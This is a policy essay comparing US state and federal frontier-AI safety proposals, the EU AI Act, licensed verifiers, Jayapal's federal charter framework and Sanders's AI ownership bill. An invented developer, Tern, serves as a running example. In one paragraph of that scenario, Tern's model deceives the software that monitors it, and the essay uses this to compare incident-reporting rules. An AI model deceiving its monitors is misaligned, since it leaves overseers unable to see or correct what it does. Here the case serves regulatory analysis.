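Tern is an invented developer in San Francisco with customers in New York, Illinois and Europe. Its revenue in 2026 is $420 million, and a sister company earns another $130 million. In the autumn of 2026, Tern finishes a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. Tern must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it must meet the EU's duties if it offers the model in Europe.

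In February 2027 Tern improves the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The state laws count later training, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations makes this a frontier model. The laws also count the revenue of companies under common control, so the combined revenue of $550 million for 2026 makes Tern a large frontier developer in all three states.

Tern must now publish a safety framework under California and New York law, and Illinois will require one from January 2028. The framework describes how Tern tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. Tern must also file with New York and Illinois details of its owners, and pay a share of the cost of administering each law. When it releases the improved model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments.

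In April, Tern's engineers find that the model has been deceiving the software that monitors it during ordinary work inside the company. If the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, Tern has 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California. Tern may not have to report it in Europe if it has caused no harm, because the AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by harm, such as a death or a disrupted power supply.

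Suppose Tern also promised in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release, and skipped the test this time. California and New York could each seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois could not penalise Tern yet, because the state's framework duty starts in 2028. The Commission could fine Tern up to $16.5 million or €15 million, whichever is more, if skipping the test also broke one of the AI Act's duties, such as the duty to evaluate the model. It could also order Tern to withdraw the model from the European market, a power the state laws do not give to anyone.

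If the owner had sold the sister company at the end of 2025, Tern's $420 million would not have made it a large developer. It would still have had to publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer could ignore these duties without risking the million-dollar fines. This looks like a mistake, because a start-up with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, and a late incident report from it could matter as much as one from a large developer.

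### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than any state's. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the three-year ban. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

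The bill on catastrophic risk is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill starts from the same 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and then sorts developers into three tiers. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes them as follows:

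| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | None, but it must report on new models and serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | An auditor certifies that it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | A licensed verifier assesses every six months whether its safety practices are adequate |

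Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons. An auditor can certify that the company asked all 50, but only the licensed verifier would have to consider whether 50 were enough. Illinois requires only the audit, so the FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies. Tern earns far too little to be a very large developer. It would need the audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and no outside check if it had spent less.

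The spending test in the U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A developer therefore could not avoid the threshold by recording a training run as a long-term asset instead of an expense.

King objects to requiring a company to pass both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had a product to sell, and nobody would assess whether its safety practices were adequate. The same could happen with smaller sums. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. King would let either test trigger the duties. That would close the gap, but it might also bring in a company with large revenue from other businesses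 and a modest AI budget, so Congress may prefer to rely on spending alone, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the June export order against Anthropic, this power would not depend on users' nationality.

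### Preemption and the "floor"

Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. This preemption is much narrower than in the June draft, and narrower than the administration's attempts to override state AI laws without Congress. The word "new" could cause disputes. Illinois, for example, had signed its law before the bill was introduced, but the law's audit duty does not begin until 2028.

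On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a different version, with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not yet been published.

It may be hard to tell which law is more protective. A state might require incident reports within 72 hours but cover only companies with $500 million in revenue, while a federal law might allow more time but cover many more companies. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to weigh speed against coverage. If it instead compared them duty by duty and company by company, the state's deadline would survive for the companies it covered. The second approach is easier to apply, but developers would have to follow the stricter parts of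 every law.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed speedup in AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and the case for preempting the frontier safety laws is weaker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have already in effect set a national standard, because developers run the same models everywhere.

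Other states have tried to copy it. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same computing and revenue thresholds and passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to become law in its present form. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will probably find the floor easier to accept than the July version.

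### Rival blueprints

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June 2026. It has also endorsed the matching state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This would give the company fairly uniform rules without waiting for Congress, but only as long as other states copied the existing laws.

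Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to do more of the work itself. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training over the past year. It sets no revenue test, so it would include a research company that sells nothing.

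ARI's main complaint about the state laws is that they let each developer decide what counts as safe. Under its plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and raise them as the science improved. The standards would cover five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research;
- large-scale manipulation;
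- loss of control and other dangers from autonomous models.

The regulator could change a technical requirement but could not lower the margin of safety. This would stop developers from quietly weakening their promises. It could also lock in an early standard that turned out to require a lot of work for little safety.

Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their AI research was being done by AI systems, and report any major change within four business days. ARI borrowed the idea from the reports that public companies send to investors. The figures would include the share of computing used for autonomous research and the share of results that a human had checked. The rules would also apply to models used only internally, which matters because a developer may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. The plan would expire after nine years unless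 Congress renewed it.

ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had applied to the June export order, which reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by Monday afternoon to keep the order in force, and Anthropic might have had its models back two weeks earlier.

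Anthropic's October 2026 draft also gives judges a central role, with thresholds of harm and court-ordered halts. Requiring a court order before any halt would protect developers better than ARI's rule, but it would be slower if a model was already helping attackers. ARI's sequence seems better for an emergency. In a slower dispute over whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, there is time to go to a judge first.

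### Licensed verifiers, registers and standards bodies

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be private firms. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under that proposal, governments set the goals and license private regulators, which compete over how to meet them. King expects private verification to attract engineers who used to work at the major AI companies and experts from insurance and AI safety institutes. He thinks developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

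Developers may also avoid verifiers with a reputation for being strict, which would tempt verifiers to be lenient. Accounting firms faced the same temptation for decades, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one the next year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence for biased or careless work, but only if it detected the problem.

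ARI would go further and have developers pay into a fund that the regulator would use to pay verifiers. Verifiers would have to rotate between developers, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from any one of them. This limit would be difficult to set in such a small market. If there were only five very large developers and the limit was 20 per cent, a verifier that did no other work would have to serve all five. ARI also thinks no healthy market for verifiers exists yet, so government examiners would do all the checking at first. They would always decide for themselves whether a framework was adequate. ARI's plan is the safer one if Congress provides enough money and the government can hire the experts, but both are uncertain.

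New York and Illinois have already created registers. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in either state without a current disclosure statement. Although this wording resembles a licence requirement, neither law gives officials grounds to refuse a complete filing, and the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The registers mainly let officials see who owns each developer and whom to call in an emergency.

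The electricity grid is another model. For decades, American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people, Congress made the standards compulsory. A private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts the standards, and industry companies vote on them. FERC then approves each standard or sends it back, but it cannot write one itself. NERC also keeps a register of the companies that must comply and can fine them, subject to FERC's review.

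An AI version of NERC would let people who understand the technical details decide them. But AI developers may have less reason than power companies to police each other. A fault at one utility can black out its neighbours, whereas an AI developer may lose public trust when a competitor's model causes a disaster but may also gain customers. An industry vote could also take longer than the life of a model. Congress could reduce the incentive problem by giving independent scientists most of the votes, though the body would then look less like NERC and more like an ordinary regulator.

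### Cheaper training and published weights

As training gets more efficient, developers will eventually build dangerous models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue thresholds solve only part of this problem. A company like Anthropic will remain a large frontier developer, but the state laws apply its framework only to its "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework would not cover a smaller, more efficient model from the same company. The state laws are therefore less entity-based than they look, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of computing thresholds still applies to this part of them.

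A law could let officials lower the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The department must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before it starts training. This counts against using test results as a trigger, because they aren't available until training is under way. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. King would allow both and add a second trigger for models that score highly on official tests of dangerous abilities. His proposal is sensible, and a company that got an unexpectedly high score could be given a grace period.

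None of this would cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply and had little revenue. California's legislators said in SB 53 that they might need another law for such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, since new dangers will usually appear in their models first. They also suggest using the best models to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure before weaker models become a threat. That would help against cyberattacks, but a better model seems less likely to protect people quickly from a new virus.

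Publishing a model's weights creates a different gap. If Tern published its weights, that would count as deployment under the state laws, so Tern would first have to follow its framework and issue a report. But someone who downloaded the model and removed its safeguards would not become a frontier developer in California or New York unless they used more than 10²⁶ operations of their own. The EU is somewhat stricter, because the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, though removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

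The best time to regulate an open model is before its developer publishes the weights. A regulator could require the developer to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and to test the model without them. This would be reasonable for American and European companies, but a Chinese developer could publish its weights without any presence in Illinois, and the state would find it very difficult to collect a penalty.

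### Restructuring

A developer might split itself into several companies so that none of them reached a threshold. All three states guard against this by adding the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control, or are under common control with, the developer, to the developer's own. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts have similar tools in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

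Cases are harder when companies work together without common control. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but probably does not control it. If Amazon funded a new laboratory in the same way, the laboratory could train a frontier model with Amazon's money and have no revenue of its own. It would not be a large frontier developer in any of the three states, although a test based on spending would cover it.

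A sale could create another gap, because the state laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model. If Tern sold its finished model to an independent company that only ran it, the buyer might not be covered. New York and Illinois require a developer to update its disclosure statement when a model changes hands, so officials would at least learn of the sale if the seller complied. Legislators could close this gap by covering anyone who acquires control of a frontier model's weights for commercial use.

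### Regulatory capture

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The industry's support is a reason to look closely at what the bill requires of developers.

The large developers probably support the state laws because the laws require little that the companies were not already doing. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Large companies often support rules that only they can afford to follow, but that is not a convincing explanation here, because the state laws spare small companies most of the duties.

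Under these laws, a developer can now be fined for ignoring its own framework, and if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish a reason within 30 days. Developers that never published a framework now have to write one. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report catastrophic risks.

A developer that can be fined for breaking the promises in its framework has a reason to make them vague. New York asks companies to describe their practices "in detail", while California and Illinois ask only how a company "approaches" them. An Illinois auditor will be able to say whether a developer followed its framework, but does not have to judge the framework's quality.

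Federal minimum standards would answer this objection, as long as the developers did not write them. ARI would let developers contribute evidence but leave the decision to the regulator, and would restrict staff from moving between the regulator, the verifiers and the companies. Those restrictions would make it harder for the regulator and verifiers to hire experts, since nearly all the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge adequacy only for the very large developers, so a company of Tern's size could still write an undemanding framework and pass its audit every time.

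## Federal charters for AI companies on the model of banks

California, New York and Illinois impose duties on frontier developers, but none of them can stop a company from becoming one. A national bank, by contrast, cannot open until the federal government grants it a charter, and it must meet continuing conditions to stay open. On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed requiring a federal charter for every AI company doing business in the United States.

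### How a bank gets and keeps its charter

Congress created national banks during the Civil War and put a Treasury official, the Comptroller of the Currency, in charge of chartering them. The founders of a new bank send the Comptroller's office a business plan, financial projections and information about the people who will run the bank. Officials consider whether those people are competent and whether the bank will have enough capital and can expect to make a profit, and the public can comment. After preliminary approval, the founders raise money and hire staff, and officials check the bank again before it opens.

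The charter limits the company to certain activities. A national bank may take deposits, make loans, deal in currency and do closely related things, but it may not run a supermarket.

Banks must also hold capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The basic requirement is 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 million of ordinary business loans therefore needs at least $8 million in capital. If it loses $5 million on those loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors.

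Examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months, and some work permanently inside the largest ones. Regulators can order a bank to change its practices, fine it, remove its managers or cap its size, all without closing it. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's size from 2018 to 2025 after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

Officials rarely revoke a bank's charter as punishment, though the Comptroller can ask a federal court to cancel it if the directors knowingly broke banking law. Far more often, a bank runs short of capital, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over and sells its accounts to another bank. This often happens over a weekend so that customers can reach their money on Monday.

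### What depends on deposits

Many of these rules exist because a bank owes its depositors money on demand but lends it out for years. Even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors ask for their money at once. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which had a state charter, withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. Capital requirements, deposit insurance and emergency loans from the Federal Reserve make such runs less likely or less harmful.

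An AI developer's customers can leave, but unlike a bank's depositors, they cannot demand back money that the company has lent out. A capital requirement would mainly protect the developer's creditors, and would do little for the victims if its model helped someone spread a virus. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that AI companies need licences because limited liability is a privilege that assumes a company can pay for the harm it causes, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

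Other bank rules, such as those on managers' fitness, on-site examination and ownership of other businesses, would transfer more easily. A developer's managers may be incompetent or dishonest, an examiner in its offices could notice problems that a yearly report would miss, and owning other businesses may create conflicts of interest.

An AI regulator might also be given the power that banking regulators have to act before a hearing. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let officials take over a savings institution first and hear its objections later, partly because a slow investigation could destroy its credit. A regulator could justify acting as quickly when a model is already helping attackers, although the reason would be to limit the harm from attacks rather than to protect the company's credit.

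National banks accept close supervision in return for insured deposits, access to Federal Reserve loans and protection from state laws that significantly interfere with their powers. Jayapal's charter would offer AI companies little except permission to operate, and states could still pass stricter laws. By late October, some of her fellow House progressives had drafted but not yet introduced a resolution against bailing out companies if an AI bubble bursts, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

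### The National AI Charter Act framework

Jayapal's proposal is a framework for legislation, not an introduced bill, although some news reports called it one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

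Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, supervise them all and manage the government's testing. Charter fees would pay for the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

The charter would change how a company is run:

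- The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- An independent chief safety officer would report to the board.
- Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
- The company would have to recognise its workers' union and bargain with it, and could not make employees train AI systems designed to replace them.

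The framework would also allow a company to own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would bar chartered companies from search, social media and several other sectors, including banking, retail and pharmaceuticals. To prevent formally separate companies from operating as one, it would ban shared executive boards, cross-ownership of shares and exclusive bundling deals. Companies that used their dominance to suppress competitors could face further separation orders.

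High-risk systems would need tests in isolated government facilities and federal approval before release, much as a new drug needs approval. Officials and certified non-profits could keep testing them after release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Developers would have to get permission to use, and pay for, copyrighted works, trade secrets and people's likenesses, and could not use certain location, shopping and health data. A "Monopoly Data Tax" and civil penalties would fund payments to Americans.

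Companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Common Dreams reports that the charter would make them more liable for harmful acts and that the worst offenders could lose their charters. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. She also says the system would ban models that pose catastrophic risks, which include any scenario in which AI could "facilitate crime". Almost any capable chatbot could help someone write a fraudulent email, so Congress would need much narrower wording.

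The proposal is also vague about what happens after a company loses its charter. When a bank closes, the FDIC keeps its accounts running, but if OpenAI closed, thousands of businesses could lose a service they depend on. Someone would also have to take charge of its model weights. Without a plan, officials might be too afraid of the disruption to revoke a charter, which is their strongest penalty.

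### Three companies under the framework

Anthropic is an AI company by any sensible definition. It was reportedly seeking a valuation near $2 trillion in its share sale, so it would need approval from Congress. It would also have to add the new directors and safety officer, and recognise a union if its workers had one.

Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so the split between infrastructure and systems would affect it less than it would affect its larger competitors. But Amazon and Google, which supply that computing power, would probably have to sell their shares in Anthropic. If Congress refused its charter, Anthropic could still owe them for computing power it had committed to buy, with no legal way to earn revenue from its models.

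Even Anthropic's case depends partly on how search is defined. Claude and ChatGPT can both search the web. If that counts as taking part in search, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to remove a feature that helps their models give current answers.

Google would have to change much more. It designs chips, runs a cloud business, develops the Gemini models and owns Search and YouTube. When asked at a conference on 1 December, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026). By the same reasoning, Google would have to separate Gemini from its data centres and chips, and also from Search and probably YouTube.

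The missing definition of "AI company" could determine whether Google Search can continue in its present form. Google has used machine learning to rank search results for more than a decade. If running such software makes a company an AI company, the rule against AI companies taking part in search would ban nearly every modern search engine. Jayapal presumably does not intend this. A definition limited to companies that develop general-purpose models would avoid the problem, but Congress would still have to decide whether Search could buy answers from an independent Gemini company.

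SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. It has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026. xAI had already acquired the social network X and built its own data centres in Memphis. Under the framework, SpaceX would have to separate Grok from both X and the data centres.

Whether SpaceX could keep Grok is less clear, because rockets are not among the sectors that Broadband Breakfast lists. If "AI company" means only the subsidiary that develops Grok, SpaceX might be able to keep it, though the ban on shared executive boards could make it hard for Elon Musk to run both companies. If the term covers the whole corporate group, SpaceX would need Congress's approval every ten years to keep launching rockets. A serious violation involving Grok could then threaten a company that NASA relies on to carry astronauts. Banking law addresses this kind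 of risk by regulating a bank's parent company and generally keeping it out of unrelated business. A similar rule would make SpaceX sell Grok, but Congress would have to write it explicitly.

Federal charters would also cause problems for smaller firms. The term "AI company" might cover a ten-person start-up that fine-tunes a published model for dentists, or a dental chain that buys the start-up's software.

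### The supporters' case

Jayapal argues that harms to privacy, workers, children and competition have the same causes, namely market power and business models built on surveillance and profit. Swenson (2026), in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, a release from Jayapal's office, adds that the harms should be handled together because separate bills let lobbyists divide the victims and stall one bill at a time. That is plausible, but a single large bill also gives all its opponents the same bill to fight.

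Supporters also want to prevent harm instead of fining companies afterwards. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, endorsed the framework and compared AI companies to nuclear operators, banks and drug makers, which must accept government conditions before they start work. Her comparison is strongest for models with dangerous abilities and weaker for many of the framework's other terms, such as a union representative on the board, which drug makers do not need in order to sell a drug.

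Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, asks why the country needs new regulations if it does not enforce the laws it has. The charter offers a partial answer, because conduct that is already illegal would also violate the charter and trigger mandatory consequences. But an authority would still have to impose those consequences, and one that was short of staff or reluctant to confront a large company could neglect a charter as easily as regulators neglect other laws.

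### Approval by Congress

The framework differs most from modern banking law in letting legislators decide whether to charter each company. Early American states also chartered each bank by a separate act, which encouraged bribery and political favours. In 1838 New York replaced this system with a general law that let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank, and Congress later followed the same principle for national banks. In some states, however, lax general laws let weak banks open and fail.

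National politics also decided the fate of the two Banks of the United States, each of which had a 20-year charter from Congress. The first closed in 1811 after the Vice President broke a Senate tie against renewal. President Jackson vetoed a new charter for the second in 1832.

An AI company's charter would be at least as exposed to political opposition. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot change someone's legal rights without passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the President. Each large company's charter would therefore probably need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, more than Democrats will have in January.

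Majority support does not guarantee renewal either. The authority of the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances exports, lapsed for five months in 2015 although majorities in both chambers of Congress supported renewing it. A company whose charter lapsed because Congress did not act would have no official decision to challenge in court.

The number of votes could also become unmanageable for Congress, which passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024, while hundreds of start-ups worldwide are worth more than $1 billion. A start-up might raise money at a valuation of $990 million just to stay with the charter authority.

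The best argument for involving Congress is that a few of these companies may become too powerful for an agency to control, and voters should have some say in whether they operate. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Congress could give voters that influence by writing the conditions for a charter into a general law and letting an agency apply them, and it could still overrule the agency's decision by passing a bill.

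### Barriers to entry

Two weeks before Jayapal released her framework, Bolt (2026) warned in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that AI regulation could cement the largest companies' dominance. Banking offers some support for this worry. Roughly a hundred new banks opened each year in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, but only about three a year in the first few years afterward, when regulators were much stricter. Federal Reserve economists attributed most of the fall to low interest rates and a weak economy, so the stricter rules were probably a smaller cause.

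The framework could also help new developers by barring cloud companies from owning models, which would leave those companies with no model of their own to favour when chips were scarce. Neutrality rules address the same favouritism one transaction at a time. Jayapal expects separating cloud companies from model developers to let more responsible models emerge. Whether these benefits outweigh the cost of a charter depends on who needs one. Limiting charters to frontier developers would exempt the dental start-up, which poses little risk and could least afford the fees, directors and certifications.

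### Constitutional limits

Congress can probably require companies that do business across state lines to hold a federal charter. It can also break up companies. In 1935 it ordered holding companies to give up electricity and gas businesses that did not belong together, and the Supreme Court upheld the law's main provision in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946).

Free speech is a bigger obstacle, since AI models produce text and the framework also covers search and social media. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok's American business, but that law was about a foreign adversary's access to users' data. A rule against owning both a model and a social network would need its own justification. Preventing conflicts of interest is a reasonable one, provided the rule doesn't depend on what either business publishes.

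Letting Congress choose which companies may operate is harder to defend. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion over where newspapers could put their vending boxes. The danger was that he could punish a critical newspaper without admitting it. Legislators voting on a charter would have even more discretion, because they do not have to give reasons. Charter decisions would be easier to defend if an agency made them under published standards and explained them.

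### What railways and banks show about separation

Around 1900 a few railways controlled most of Pennsylvania's anthracite coal and also carried their competitors' coal to market. Congress responded in 1906 by barring railways from carrying most goods that they owned or produced. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1909 but decided that owning shares in a coal company was different from owning its coal, so a railway could keep its mines in a subsidiary. The Court did not order the Reading company to separate its railway and coal businesses until 1920. This history supports the framework's ban on cross-ownership, because separation would achieve little if Google could move Gemini into a subsidiary and keep the shares.

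Britain's railways show the problems with dividing a system whose parts have to work closely together. In the 1990s, Britain separated the ownership of track from the running of trains. In 2000, a cracked rail derailed a train at Hatfield, killing four people, and Railtrack, the track company, collapsed the next year. Railtrack's reliance on outside contractors for maintenance was probably a more direct cause than its separation from the train companies, though critics blamed the fragmentation of the industry. The separation also meant that the industry had to employ people to decide which company had caused each delay, an expense that a single railway would largely have avoided.

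Jayapal's main comparison is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks and gave each firm a year to choose between the two. J.P. Morgan kept its deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley, so large financial companies could survive a separation.

It is unclear whether the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 needed to separate commercial from investment banking. Congress suspected banks of selling the public bad securities to benefit themselves. In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that securities sold by commercial banks before the act had defaulted less often than similar ones sold by independent investment banks. The 2008 crisis does not settle the argument either. Citigroup, which combined businesses the act had kept apart, needed a bailout, but Lehman Brothers, an independent investment bank, also failed.

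Glass-Steagall also shows how an agency can weaken a law by interpreting a loosely defined term. The act barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in securities. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let a bank's affiliate earn up to 5 per cent of its revenue from restricted securities work, later 10 and then 25 per cent. Congress repealed the limits on affiliation in 1999, by which time they had lost much of their force. If Congress left "AI company" undefined, an agency could weaken a charter act in the same way.

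Separation would reduce some useful investment in AI. Google can design a chip for its next model, and it is more willing to fund the research if it knows the model will use the chip. Amazon's purchase of Anthropic shares gave the developer money when it had little revenue. But Anthropic became a leading developer while renting computers from companies that sell competing models, so a developer does not have to own its infrastructure. The money that cloud companies invest in new developers would be harder to replace. Banning cloud companies from holding voting rights or board seats in developers would address much of the conflict of interest and still let them invest.

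### Senator Sanders's ownership bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a share of AI companies instead of requiring them to get permission to operate. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Jayapal's framework has no comparable definition of the companies it would cover.

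Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and an investor who had owned 10 per cent would be left with 5. The government would receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. It would also receive a matching stake whenever the company issued more shares. Companies would probably argue that this takes their property without compensation, even if Congress calls it a tax.

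| | National bank charter | Jayapal's framework | Sanders's June bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | National banks | AI companies, with no definition | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI revenue |
| What act does it regulate? | Banking under a federal charter | Operating as an AI company | Earning that revenue, and combining AI with other businesses |
| Which authority has jurisdiction? | The Comptroller | Congress or a new charter authority | The Treasury, the FTC and a new commission |
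| What duty follows? | Stay within banking, hold capital and accept inspections | Obtain a charter and meet its conditions | Hand over half the shares and leave other businesses |
| What happens on breach? | Orders, fines, removal of managers or closure | Shutdown, loss of the charter and possible criminal charges | The public's stake can rise to 60 per cent |

The bill also requires separation, but it would let an AI company keep its data centres, chips and models together. The company could not run or invest in any other business, or belong to a company that did. Google could therefore keep Gemini with its data centres but would have to separate both from Search, and SpaceX would have to give up xAI. They would have 90 days to do so, whereas AT&T had about two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s.

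A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint representatives to each board, who could put workers, safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. The bill also forbids it to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. If a new kind of model proved dangerous, the commission might struggle to make OpenAI and Anthropic delay their versions together, whereas Jayapal's charter authority could apply one rule to both.

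The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* puts the fund's likely value at about $7 trillion and the annual payment at more than $1,000 a person. These figures are consistent, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Companies that are losing money or spending heavily on computers might not pay any.

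Ownership would also give the government a financial reason to tolerate harm. The New Republic calls the shares a profitable but "toxic" asset, because the companies' success depends partly on replacing workers and using huge amounts of electricity. In *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, Perticone points out that Sanders's own proposed moratorium on new data centres would reduce the value of the public's shares.

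In addition to his ownership proposal, Sanders introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at most intellectual tasks or that could destroy humanity or take away its control. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would also require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate.
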